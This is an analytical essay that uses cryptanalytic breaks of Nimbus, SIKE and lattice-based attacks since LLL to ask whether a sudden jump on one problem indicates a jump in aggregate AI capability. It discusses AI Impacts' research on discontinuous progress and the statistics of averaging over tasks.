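# Whether a sudden break of one cipher says anything about AI capability as a whole

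## What a cryptanalytic break is and how averages treat a jump

Cryptanalysis is the study of ways to defeat ciphers, and progress in it sometimes comes in very large steps. For example, in September 2000 Alexis Machado submitted the cipher Nimbus to NESSIE, a European project that gathered and tested new cryptographic designs. Machado believed that nobody could break it with less work than trying all 2^128 possible keys. Within a year, Vladimir Furman of the Technion in Haifa had an attack that took 256 chosen messages and about 2^10 (roughly a thousand) units of work. This reduced the work by a factor of 2^118, a number with 36 digits.

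People who forecast artificial intelligence are interested in such cases because they want to know whether AI could also improve overnight by a huge factor. A weakness of the comparison is that Nimbus is one problem, while observers usually judge AI by its aggregate capability, meaning its performance over many tasks, summarised by an average or some other stated rule. A large jump on one task can leave that summary almost unchanged, though it can also be the first visible sign of a change that affects performance on all the tasks together.

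A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret key can unscramble it. Nimbus is a block cipher that uses a 128-bit key to turn 64 bits (zeros and ones) of readable text, called plaintext, into 64 bits of scrambled text, called ciphertext. The procedure is public and only the key is secret. An attack is any method of recovering the key or unscrambling messages without it. Trying every key in turn, called brute force, would eventually find the key, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys, far too many for any computer to try.

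Cryptographers measure the best known attack on a cipher by the number of operations it takes, written as a power of two. The *security strength* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a scheme that takes 2^N operations to break as having N bits of security. Each lost bit halves the number of operations, so losing ten bits divides it by about 1,000 and losing twenty divides it by about a million. The cipher Nimbus went from 128 bits of security to 10.

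The number doesn't specify what counts as an "operation" (for Nimbus, one full encryption) or include what else the attacker needs. Furman's attack needs 256 chosen plaintexts, which are texts that the attacker picks and somehow gets the victim to encrypt under the unknown key. The number also describes only the best *known* attack. Nimbus was just as weak when Machado submitted it as when Furman published, so the 118-bit drop reflected only a change in what people knew about the cipher.

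Cryptographers call an attack a break if it takes clearly less computation than the designers claimed, whether or not anyone can run it. A 2011 attack on AES-128, a standard block cipher, takes about 2^126.1 encryptions instead of 2^128. This is still far too many to run in practice, and it is debatable whether a reduction by a factor of nearly four counts as "clearly" less. The attack on Nimbus is clearly a break, since it takes 2^10 encryptions, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

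### How the attack on Nimbus works

*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, develops differential cryptanalysis as a general attack on ciphers that repeat one scrambling step many times. The attacker encrypts pairs of plaintexts that differ in a fixed pattern of bits and tracks how that difference changes through the cipher. A good cipher destroys the pattern. If a pattern survives more often than it would by chance, the pairs in which it survives reveal information about the key.

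Nimbus encrypts a 64-bit block in five rounds. Each round combines the block with a secret subkey by exclusive-or (XOR), which flips the block's bits wherever the subkey has a 1. The round then reverses the order of the bits and multiplies the result by a second secret subkey, which is always odd, keeping only the lowest 64 bits of the product. Multiplication was considered a good defence against differential attacks.

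Furman (2002), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of Nimbus*, found a difference that gets through all three operations. It is a 0, then 62 ones, then a 0, so the two texts in a pair differ in every bit except the first and last. The XOR doesn't change this difference, because it flips the same bits in both texts. The reversal doesn't change it either, because the pattern reads the same in both directions.

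The remaining step is the multiplication. If two such numbers both end in 1, they always add up to 2^63, ignoring anything that overflows 64 bits. Multiplying both by the same odd number keeps the sum at 2^63, because any odd multiple of 2^63 leaves a remainder of 2^63 when divided by 2^64. Two numbers that end in 1 and have that sum must differ in the same pattern as before, so the difference always survives. If both numbers end in 0, it survives for only two of the 2^63 possible multipliers. The pattern therefore passes a round with a probability of almost exactly one half over random inputs.

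The pattern survives five rounds with probability 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 2^64 for a pattern that appears by chance. Furman arranges the 256 plaintexts in four groups of 32 pairs, and the groups differ from one another only in the first and last bits. Exactly one group is certain to keep the pattern through the first two rounds, and about four of its 32 pairs still have it after the fifth, which identifies the group. Pairs that kept the pattern for four rounds and lost it in the fifth yield an equation for the last multiplier. Once the attacker knows that multiplier, they can undo the last multiplication and repeat the process one round earlier. At the end about 1,024 candidate sets of subkeys remain, and a test on one or two plaintexts identifies the right one. The attack never finds the original 128-bit key, but the subkeys are enough to encrypt and decrypt.

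The only new knowledge here is a couple of facts about what odd multipliers do to certain differences. These facts hold wherever a cipher multiplies by an odd number, and Furman drew the general lesson that multiplication does not necessarily protect a cipher. But the collapse to 2^10 also depended on a coincidence in the design. Machado had added bit reversal, and the dangerous pattern happens to be a palindrome. A cipher that rearranged its bits in some other way would probably have required a different attack.

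### Why forecasters of AI took it up

Nimbus came into the discussion of AI through an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that surpass human intelligence. The host, Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, commented that technology almost always improves fairly smoothly, and asked why people nevertheless expect a jump on both of the main routes to superintelligence, copying brains and designing AI from scratch (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*). Paul Crowley agreed that small steps are the norm and suggested listing exceptions, starting with nuclear bombs and cryptanalysis. When Grace asked whether the practical effort of an attack really falls that steeply or whether the figures are theoretical, Crowley cited Furman's paper.

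Crowley noted that collapses of this kind are rare among ciphers that have been around for a long time, and that Nimbus was broken less than a year after it was published. These qualifications considerably weaken the example. The figure of 2^128 was one designer's estimate, made before outsiders had tried hard to disprove it, so part of what looks like a leap in cryptanalysis is the first serious examination of a new design.

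*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, says that a large jump makes it more plausible that one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, or that AGI arrives in a single event with little warning. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. One argument for expecting a jump resembles the Nimbus story. If intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, researchers might find it in one step, and that step would be very valuable. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long dispute centred on this possibility. AI Impacts found the argument weak because people have invented many simple things and few of them produced large jumps, but it considered the question open.

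### Jumps measured in years

A claim that jumps are rare needs a definition of a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what was expected from the past trend, and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity growing by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A discontinuity of ten to a hundred years is "moderate", and one of more than a hundred is "large". The researchers called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

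Researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. Ten events produced a large and robust discontinuity in at least one trend, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust ones. On average, the large, robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

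AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. That frequency is too high to apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found 12 "big" discontinuities in a separate sample of 50 technologies. If a third of those held up under closer study, the rate would be about 4 in 50, and its author thought even that might be too high.

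Furman's attack on Nimbus helped start this discussion, but it would not qualify as a discontinuity under the rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Those rules exclude any point with fewer than two predecessors, because there is no earlier trend to compare it with, and the only previous attack on Nimbus was brute force. The jump is therefore enormous in bits but cannot be measured in years of earlier progress.

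The collection offers some evidence on narrow and broad measures. The researchers sorted their trends by how close each was to the purpose of the activity. The size of a ship is a "feature", which is good to have but is not the purpose of shipping. Cotton ginned per person per day is a "performance proxy", since it is close to what a cotton gin is for. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the six product performance proxies averaged 0.3. The gap is wide, though six trends are few and the sorting was a matter of judgement.

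A technology can jump far ahead on one measure without doing so on another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though on weak evidence. The transatlantic cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, which was revolutionary for short messages. Grace (2020) calculated in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

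Grace expected narrow trends to be jumpier than broad ones, because jumps in narrow trends average out. The top speed of Volkswagens should therefore be jumpier than the top speed of cars, which should be jumpier than the top speed of all transport. But Grace also noticed that a broad record can jump when the narrow trend beneath it is gradual. Aeroplanes improved year by year before they had the range to cross an ocean, and when they first did so, in 1919, they travelled at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Averaging doesn't smooth a record like this because it depends only on the best competitor, so it can jump whenever a new competitor overtakes the old one.

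If a jump in a narrow skill matters, it ought to show up in a broader measure as well. AI Impacts argued that a new AI trait that transformed the economy would also cause a jump in things people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a reasonable test if the broader measure can register a jump, but an average over many tasks often cannot.

### What an average does to a jump

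In an equally weighted average over N tasks, a jump of size d on one task moves the average by d/N. If a break lowers the security of one of 50 encryption schemes by 26 bits, it reduces the work needed to attack that scheme by a factor of 67 million, but the mean security of the fifty falls by only 26/50, or 0.52 bits. Reducing the work of all fifty attacks by a factor of about 1.4 would lower the mean by the same amount. Even the 118 bits of Nimbus would lower the mean by only 2.36 bits. Equal weights are a choice. If one scheme protected half of all traffic and counted for half of the average, losing the same 26 bits would lower the average by 13 bits.

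So far only one task has moved. To see what happens when several can, let each task's score change over a year by an amount with standard deviation s, the usual measure of spread, and let r be the correlation between the changes on any two tasks. At r = 0 they have no tendency to move together, and at r = 1 they move in lockstep. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, collects N terms of size s² from the single tasks and N(N − 1) terms of size r·s² from the pairs, all divided by N². That simplifies to

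Var(average) = s² [ r + (1 − r)/N ].

The second term shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and the first does not. With s = 10 points, the standard deviation of the average comes out as follows:

| Number of tasks | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Averaging a hundred independent tasks removes nine tenths of the movement. If the correlation between tasks is 0.3, averaging removes less than half, and increasing the number of tasks to 10,000 makes almost no difference. Even at a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice in a scatter plot, the shared term is about as large as the independent one for a hundred tasks.

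The standard deviation does not show whether the movement is gradual or sudden. A task that stands still in most years but has a 1% chance each year of jumping by 100 points, from unsolved to solved, also has an s of very nearly 10. If a hundred such tasks are independent, their average rises in the early years by about one point a year, give or take one. Over a decade that looks like fairly steady progress, although none of the tasks improved gradually. If the same hundred tasks can only jump all at once, still with a 1% chance each year, the average stays flat, typically for decades, and then goes from 0 to 100 within a year. Each task on its own behaves the same way in both cases, so someone who watched only one could not tell which case it was in. Anyone who tries to judge the state of AI from one broken cipher has the same problem.

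The two worlds differ in whether there is a common factor, a shared cause that makes scores on many tasks rise and fall together. Each task's change can be split into a shared part, with variance r·s², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging cancels the separate parts against one another but leaves the shared part. If a new training method raises the shared part by five points, the average rises by five points, whether it covers ten tasks or ten thousand.

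The correlation r is between changes over time. Test scores can also correlate across systems, so that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. A common factor may lie behind both correlations, but neither can be calculated from the other. The value of r can also change within a field. Fifty schemes that rest on fifty unrelated mathematical problems would have an r near zero. If all fifty were rebuilt on one problem, a single discovery could break them all, even if the cryptanalysts were no more skilled than before.

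### The choice of scale

Combining tasks into one score requires a common scale, and the size of a jump depends on which scale is used. In the earlier example of fifty schemes with 128 bits of security each, a break that takes one scheme to 102 bits lowers the mean by 0.52 bits. If the score is instead the share of schemes that somebody can break in practice, the same break leaves it unchanged, because 2^102 operations are still infeasible. A collapse to 10 bits, like that of Nimbus, would raise this share by two percentage points, and so would a collapse to 40 bits, because the score counts each broken scheme only once. The mean would still distinguish the two collapses, because it uses the logarithm of the number of operations, which can keep falling after an attack becomes practical.

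A third option is to average the raw number of operations. Either break then lowers the mean by only 2%, because the 49 intact schemes account for practically all of the total.

None of these scales is correct in general. The logarithm is better for measuring how far knowledge has advanced, and the capped score is better for counting how many new things people can do. Most AI tests are capped because they score each item as right or wrong, so they understate a deep advance on a single problem. They also prevent one spectacular result from outweighing all the others, which is a good reason to use them.

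AI Impacts ran into the same difficulty with physical technologies. The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fits the warships of the period better. AI Impacts also measured AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, by its error rate and by the logarithm and inverse of that rate. It found no discontinuity of more than ten years on any of these scales. This is some evidence that the result does not depend on the scale, although the trend before AlexNet covered only two years of the contest.

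### Other ways to combine tasks

An average is also only one way of combining tasks. Under a weakest-link rule, the result is that of the worst task, as in a system that relies on several schemes and fails as soon as one of them does. A best-shot rule takes the best task instead, as with the Atlantic speed record, where one aeroplane was enough. Many real activities fall between these rules and the plain average, and economists' production functions and Amdahl's law in computing describe some of the possibilities. The choice of rule can matter as much as the correlation. The 26-bit loss that lowered the mean of fifty schemes by 0.52 bits would lower the security of a system that needs all fifty by the full 26.

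A break of one scheme shows only the size of the jump on that scheme. To draw a conclusion about aggregate capability, one would also need to know how strongly progress on the other tasks correlates with progress on this one, and how the tasks are combined into the aggregate.

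## SIKE, 2022: a complete break that stayed with one scheme

Nimbus was less than a year old when Furman broke it, and few people had tried before him. SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) is harder to dismiss as an untested design. It is based on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, and in 11 years nobody had found an attack that threatened SIKE's parameters. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its search for cryptography that will withstand quantum computers. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovers a secret key in about an hour on one processor core.

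SIKE lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. NIST had already chosen another scheme, Kyber, for this job and kept SIKE for further study, along with three schemes based on error-correcting codes. SIKE was the only entry built on isogenies. *An attack on SIDH with arbitrary starting curve* (Maino and Martindale, 2022) described isogenies as giving short keys but slow computation.

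### Secret paths between curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x, together with a rule for adding two solutions ("points") to get a third. One extra point, written 0, behaves like zero. In cryptography the coordinates come from a finite number system, so each curve has finitely many points.

An isogeny is a map φ from one elliptic curve to another that respects addition, so that φ(P + Q) = φ(P) + φ(Q), and that doesn't send every point to 0. The points it does send to 0 form its kernel. For the isogenies in SIKE, the degree is the number of points in the kernel. The kernel determines the isogeny, and standard formulas compute the map from it when the degree is a product of small primes. An isogeny of degree 2^216, for example, is a chain of 216 steps of degree 2, like a path through an enormous network of curves. Following a known path is quick,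 but finding one given only the two end curves is the general isogeny problem, and the best known methods for solving it take exponential time.

In SIKEp434, the smallest version submitted to NIST, Alice and Bob start at the same public curve. Alice takes 216 secret steps of degree 2, and Bob takes 137 secret steps of degree 3. They send each other the curves they reach. Each must then repeat their own path from the other's curve. This brings them to equivalent curves, from which both compute the same key.

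Alice's directions work only on the starting curve. Her path comes from the point P + sQ, where P and Q are public and the number s is her secret. To continue from Bob's curve, she needs the matching point there. Bob therefore publishes φ(P) and φ(Q), the images of the two public points under his secret isogeny φ, and Alice computes φ(P) + sφ(Q). She does the same for him with another pair of points. P and Q are torsion points, which means adding either to itself a certain number of times (here 2^216) gives 0.

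These extra points are where the design failed. An eavesdropper on SIKE sees two curves and what the secret isogeny does to P and Q, and therefore to every sum of their multiples, 2^432 points in all. Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that such data can reveal the isogeny if one party's path is much longer than the other's. SIKE's paths are nearly equal in length, and as late as early July 2022, *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems* (Kutas, 2022) stated that these attacks did not affect it.

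### How the attack used the extra points

The simplest version of the attack is one that Castryck (2023), in *Breaking SIKE*, worked through for an audience in Quito. Let φ go from curve E to curve E′ with known degree d, and let the torsion points have order N. Suppose that N is larger than d and that N − d happens to be a perfect square, k². Every isogeny has a dual φ̂ that goes back from E′ to E, and applying φ and then φ̂ multiplies a point by d. Now define a map on pairs of points, with X on E and Y on E′:

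Φ(X, Y) = (kX + φ̂(Y), −φ(X) + kY).

The attacker can't use this formula, because it contains the secret φ, but they can find its kernel. The formula maps the pair (kP, φ(P)) to zero. The first coordinate is k²P + dP = NP, which is 0 because P has order N, and the second is −kφ(P) + kφ(P) = 0. The attacker knows kP because P is public, and φ(P) because Bob published it. The same works for Q, and the two pairs generate the whole kernel.

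Since a kernel determines its isogeny, the attacker can now compute Φ without knowing φ. Φ is an isogeny between two-dimensional objects, and when N is a power of 2, it splits into small steps that the attacker can compute with nineteenth-century formulas. Applying Φ to (X, 0) gives (kX, −φ(X)), so the attacker can evaluate Bob's secret isogeny φ at any point X and easily recover his key.

In practice N − d is almost never a square, and in SIKEp434 it is negative, since 3^137 is slightly larger than 2^216. Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, got round both obstacles. They guessed the first few steps of Bob's path, which leaves a shorter path to find and so a smaller d. They also used an extra map from SIKE's starting curve to itself, which behaves like twice the square root of −1. With this map, the difference only has to have the form u² + 4v², and adjusting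 the numbers a little soon produces a difference of that form.

Their original attack instead used the two-dimensional isogeny to test each guess. A 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani implies that the computation ends at a pair of elliptic curves after a correct guess, and it almost certainly ends at a different kind of surface after a wrong one. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, counted about p³/2880 surfaces of the other kind and p²/288 pairs, where p is the 434-bit prime behind the scheme, so a wrong guess passes the test with probability about 10/p. The attacker can therefore find Bob's key one or two base-3 digits at a time, with a few hundred tests.

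The first running times, all for a single core, appeared on NIST's discussion forum the day the paper came out, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a thread opened by Doge Protocol (2022). By April 2023, the times in Castryck and Decru's Eurocrypt slides were much shorter.

| Parameters | NIST security level | July 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft challenge, 182 bits | none | 4 min | 55 s |
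| Microsoft challenge, 217 bits | none | 6 min | 85 s |
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 min | 10 min |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 h 19 min | 20 min |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 h 15 min | 55 min |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 h 37 min | 3 h 15 min |

The best earlier attack took about p^(1/4) operations, or roughly 2^108 for SIKEp434. An hour on a 3 GHz core is about 2^43 cycles. The units differ, so the comparison is rough, but SIKE lost about 65 bits of security in one day. Longer keys would not have protected it, because going from SIKEp434 to SIKEp751 multiplies the old attack's operations by about 2^79 but the new attack's running time by only 20.

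### Twelve days of hope for a repair

Jao replied on the forum within a quarter of an hour, calling the result legitimate and very impressive. He mentioned that generating a random starting curve might repair the scheme, because the attack seemed to need the special one. He also warned that the attack might turn out not to need that curve, since "attacks always get better, never worse".

It was spurious. On 8 August, Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale posted an attack that works from any starting curve, which they had found largely independently. It needs N − d, or an adjusted version of it, to be a product of fairly small primes. De Feo then showed that such adjustments make the attack subexponential, which is much faster than the old attack but slower than Castryck and Decru's. The later joint version, *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, reads the secret isogeny directly from the two-dimensional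 one, without testing one digit after another.

Damien Robert's paper, *Breaking SIDH in Polynomial Time*, followed on 11 August. Robert took four copies of each curve, and so worked in eight dimensions, which let him replace the single square k² with a sum of four squares. Lagrange proved in the eighteenth century that every positive integer is such a sum, so the four squares always exist. The attack therefore works for every starting curve, and Robert proved this, whereas the earlier attacks had relied on plausible assumptions. For small primes such as 2 and 3, the computation the attack needs grows with key size about as slowly as the computation needed to use SIDH honestly.

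### How far the damage went

The attack works only if the attacker knows the degree of the secret isogeny and has the images of enough torsion points. Two other schemes, B-SIDH and Séta, met both conditions and were broken along with SIKE. The break also affected at least one deployed product, the xx messenger, which had used SIDH. In *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)"* (2022), xx network announced that it was looking into moving to CSIDH, another isogeny scheme.

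CSIDH survived because Alice's and Bob's secret steps commute. Each can apply their own steps to the other's curve and reach the same curve, so neither has to publish images of points. The signature schemes CSI-FiSh and SQIsign don't publish images under a secret isogeny either. SQIsign relies on the difficulty of computing a curve's endomorphism ring, the set of all its maps to itself. It is still a candidate for standardisation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). This account covers only public attacks, since Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have made cryptographic discoveries they have not published.

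Some researchers tried to save SIDH itself. In a variant called M-SIDH, Bob multiplies both images by a secret number before he publishes them. In 2023, Castryck and Frederik Vercauteren broke only some instances of M-SIDH, in particular those with certain starting curves.

The attack does not solve the general isogeny problem. Half of each kernel element is φ(P), the image of a torsion point, so an attacker who has only the two curves can't write the kernel down and can't start the computation. A reduction translates one problem into another, so that a fast method for the second also solves the first. But reducing the general problem to SIKE's would require finding the images of the torsion points, which, after Robert's work, is as hard as finding the isogeny itself. None of this proves that the general problem is hard, but it still looks as hard as it did in June 2022.

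The attack changed nothing outside isogeny-based cryptography. In July 2022, NIST had just chosen four schemes as standards and was still considering four others, including SIKE. If SIKE loses 65 bits of security, the mean across all eight falls by about 8 bits, even though the other seven are unchanged. Those seven are based on lattices, error-correcting codes or hash functions. (AI has since found a quantum attack on structured lattices, but it is far from practical according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).) Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had broken another NIST candidate, the signature scheme Rainbow, 17 years after its invention. Rainbow is based on systems of polynomial equations, and that attack had nothing to do with isogenies. The two breaks had no common cause beyond the attention that NIST's competition drew to all the candidates.

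### The attack as a building tool

The technique did transfer to one other use, which is describing isogenies compactly. Before 2022, cryptographers could work efficiently with an isogeny mainly when its degree was a product of small primes, because only then could they split it into small steps. Robert realised that the attack removes this limit, because honest users can also use it to reconstruct an isogeny from its degree and the images of two torsion points. That information now serves as a compact description of any isogeny, provided that the order of the points is more than twice the square root of the degree.

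Designers took this up quickly. SQIsignHD, a version of SQIsign that uses higher-dimensional isogenies, appeared in 2023, and two-dimensional versions followed in 2024. Four of the eight people who designed SQIsign2D-West, one of the two-dimensional versions, had written papers on the attack: Maino, Robert, Giacomo Pope and Benjamin Wesolowski. The SQIsign (2025) specification reports about 30 milliseconds for signing and 1.5 for verification on a desktop processor, and describes considerable improvements over earlier versions. Robert also derived faster algorithms for older problems in number theory, such as counting the points on certain curves. *A Simple and Unified Approach for Proving Knowledge of Isogenies* (Vercauteren, 2026) uses the same embedding to let someone prove that they know a secret isogeny without revealing it, even in CSIDH-type schemes.

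So a single insight broke three schemes and improved several others. A measure of security would have shown only the losses, because the gains were in speed or functionality. All of these effects stayed close to isogenies, and Kani's theorem did not help anyone attack code-based schemes or hash functions.

### What follows for AI

Humans found this attack using a theorem from 1997 and ordinary computer algebra software, so it is almost no evidence about what AI could do in 2022 or how fast it would improve. It is also a weak analogy for a general jump in AI, because the size of the collapse depended on a feature of one design. The closest parallel in AI is probably a benchmark with a hidden shortcut, where a score can leap once somebody finds the shortcut even though nothing else has improved.

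I think SIKE is still a warning about how well experts can judge the difficulty of a single problem. Many capable people had studied the scheme, and NIST thought it worth another round, but 25 days later it was broken. Castryck himself asked whether cryptographers underestimate the risk of an algorithmic breakthrough, even against the long-studied problems of factoring and discrete logarithms. A decade of failed attempts is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems to the people who made them, and a forecaster who is 99% sure that a particular problem will stay unsolved should treat SIKE as a reason for doubt.

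The experts' error was smaller than this summary suggests, though. NIST had held SIKE back for more study instead of standardising it, and specialists had worried about the published points from the beginning. SIKE is also famous because it was broken, and a fair estimate of how often experts are wrong would have to count the schemes of the same age that remain unbroken. Research on ciphers also exposes only overestimates of security, because a new attack can lower the estimate but no discovery can make a published attack slower. Forecasts of AI can err in either direction, so the record of broken ciphers can't show whether they tend to be too high or too low.

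The reply therefore supports wide error bars on any one problem, and Castryck's advice to use hybrid encryption for long-term secrets fits that conclusion. Hybrid encryption combines two schemes so that an attacker has to break both, which protects against a surprise like SIKE as long as the two schemes don't share a weakness.

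## Lattice attacks of 1982 and 2026: one method against many schemes

Lattice reduction is older than the method that broke SIKE and has spread more widely, since the SIKE method never went far beyond isogenies. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published an algorithm, now called LLL, for finding short vectors in lattices. They wanted to factor polynomials, but others later used it against knapsack ciphers, RSA keys and digital signatures. If any single insight in cryptanalysis should have advanced many tasks at once, it was this one, yet its effects took decades to arrive.

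In November 2026 Anthropic published another lattice algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models. It applies to a problem that several encryption standards share, and so far it has made none of them easier to break.

### Short vectors

A lattice is a regular grid of points. In the plane, you can build one from two arrows (vectors) that point in different directions by marking every point you can reach from the origin by adding or subtracting whole numbers of them. The two arrows form a basis of the lattice. Every lattice has infinitely many bases, some made of short arrows and some of very long ones. The short-vector problem is to find the shortest arrow from the origin to another lattice point, given any basis.

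Take the basis (5, 6) and (12, 13), with squared lengths 61 and 313. The longer vector overlaps heavily with the shorter one. To measure the overlap, multiply matching coordinates and add, which gives 5 × 12 + 6 × 13 = 138, and divide by 61. The answer is 2.26, so subtract (5, 6) twice:

(12, 13) − 2 × (5, 6) = (2, 1).

This vector has a squared length of only 5, so it now becomes the shorter one. The overlap of (5, 6) with it is 16/5 = 3.2, so subtract it three times:

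(5, 6) − 3 × (2, 1) = (−1, 3).

The remaining overlap is 1/5, which rounds to zero, so the procedure stops with the new basis (2, 1) and (−1, 3). Every lattice point is x times the first vector plus y times the second, where x and y are whole numbers, and its squared length is 5x² + 2xy + 10y². This is at least 5 unless x and y are both zero, so (2, 1) is a shortest vector.

This method always finds the shortest vector in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to find it in hundreds of dimensions, where the best known exact methods take exponential time.

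### How LLL works

LLL extends the hand method to n vectors, b₁ to bₙ, by working on neighbouring pairs. It starts at k = 2 and repeats these steps until k passes n:

1. Subtract whole multiples of the earlier vectors from b_k, until b_k overlaps with each earlier direction by at most one half.
2. Compare b_k with b_(k−1), counting only the part of each that is perpendicular to all the vectors before the pair. If the squared length for b_k is at least 3/4 of that for b_(k−1), move on to k + 1.
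3. Otherwise swap the two vectors and go back one place (or stay at k = 2).

The 3/4 ensures that the algorithm finishes quickly. The proof uses the product, over all i, of the squared volume of the box that the first i vectors span. Each swap reduces this product to less than 3/4 of its previous value, and the other steps don't change it. If the coordinates are whole numbers, the product is a positive whole number and can't fall below 1, so the number of swaps is at most proportional to the logarithm of the starting product. With 1 in place of 3/4, a swap might barely reduce the product, and this argument would fail.

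LLL finds a fairly short vector, but not necessarily the shortest. When it stops, the newly perpendicular part of each vector has at least half the squared length of the one before (3/4 minus the 1/4 that the permitted overlap can contribute). No lattice vector is shorter than the smallest of these parts, so b₁ is at most 2^((n−1)/2) times as long as the shortest vector. This factor is about 23 in ten dimensions and about 2^250 in 500. LLL usually does much better than this bound, but it works best when the wanted vector is enormously shorter than everything else in the lattice.

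### Thirty-five years of uses

Factoring polynomials is such a problem. It is easy if one keeps only the remainders of the coefficients after division by a prime, but the resulting factors may not match any true ones. For example, x⁴ + 1 has no factors with whole-number coefficients, yet modulo 5 it equals (x² + 2)(x² + 3). Hans Zassenhaus's 1969 method tried combinations of such factors, which can take exponential time. The 1982 paper instead forms a lattice from the multiples of one such factor, modulo a high power of the prime. The true factor has small coefficients, so it is a short vector in this lattice. Raising the power of the prime makes the unwanted vectors longer, so LLL can find the true factor despite its imprecision.

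This was the first provably polynomial-time algorithm for the task, but in practice it was usually slower than Zassenhaus's. In 2002, Mark van Hoeij achieved a practical speedup by using LLL differently, to pick out the right combination of factors.

Knapsack ciphers fell much faster. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman had proposed the original one in 1978. Its public key is a list of large numbers, and the sender adds up the numbers at the positions where the message has a 1. With the numbers 89, 131 and 172, the message 101 becomes 89 + 172 = 261. An eavesdropper has to work out which numbers add up to 261, and can do so with the lattice that these four vectors generate:

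(1, 0, 0, 89), (0, 1, 0, 131), (0, 0, 1, 172), (0, 0, 0, 261).

Adding the vectors that contain 89 and 172, then subtracting the one that contains 261, gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is the message followed by a zero. No nonzero vector in the lattice is shorter.

Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko presented this general attack in 1983. It works best on knapsacks whose numbers are very long relative to how many there are. Adi Shamir had already broken the basic Merkle–Hellman cipher in 1982, using a related algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra, and Leonard Adleman had used LLL against a variant. In 1984 Ernest Brickell broke the version that disguises its numbers repeatedly. Another knapsack cipher, Chor–Rivest, remained unbroken until 1998, when Serge Vaudenay broke its proposed parameters with a mostly algebraic attack.

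RSA, the best-known public-key system, took longer. An RSA user publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The sender raises the message to the power e and transmits the remainder modulo N. Suppose e = 3 and the attacker knows all of the message except the last part, x. The ciphertext then gives a cubic equation for x modulo N. Equations modulo N are generally hard to solve without the factors of N, but a small solution can be easier to find. For example, if 3x − 12 is a multiple of 1,000 and x lies between 0 and 99, then 3x − 12 is between −12 and 285. The only multiple of 1,000 in that range is 0, so x = 4.

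Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 how to create this situation deliberately. The attacker writes down many polynomials whose values at the unknown x must all be multiples of a power of N. Their combinations form a lattice, and LLL finds a combination with small coefficients. If x is small, the value of this combination at x is too small to be any multiple except zero, so ordinary algebra can solve for x. For an equation of degree d, the method finds any solution smaller than about N^(1/d). With e = 3 and a 2,048-bit N, it can recover roughly 680 unknown bits. Coppersmith also showed how to factor N when the attacker knows the top half of the bits of one prime. Neither attack threatens RSA with proper random padding and properly chosen primes.

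In 2001, Nick Howgrave-Graham and Nigel Smart used lattices to recover signing keys when part of each signature's secret random number had leaked. In 2017, researchers found that a library in Infineon chips chose its RSA primes in a predictable pattern, and they adapted Coppersmith's method to recover the keys. The flaw affected some 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

The single insight behind LLL therefore led to several separate jumps in what cryptographers could break. Each use began with someone finding a lattice in which the answer was a short vector, and for RSA that was arguably as hard as inventing LLL. Knapsack ciphers were broken within two years because their equations were already close to that form and many cryptographers were trying to break them. Some of the other attacks may have taken longer only because nobody was looking for them, not because the lattice was hard to find,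 and we can't tell which from the historical record.

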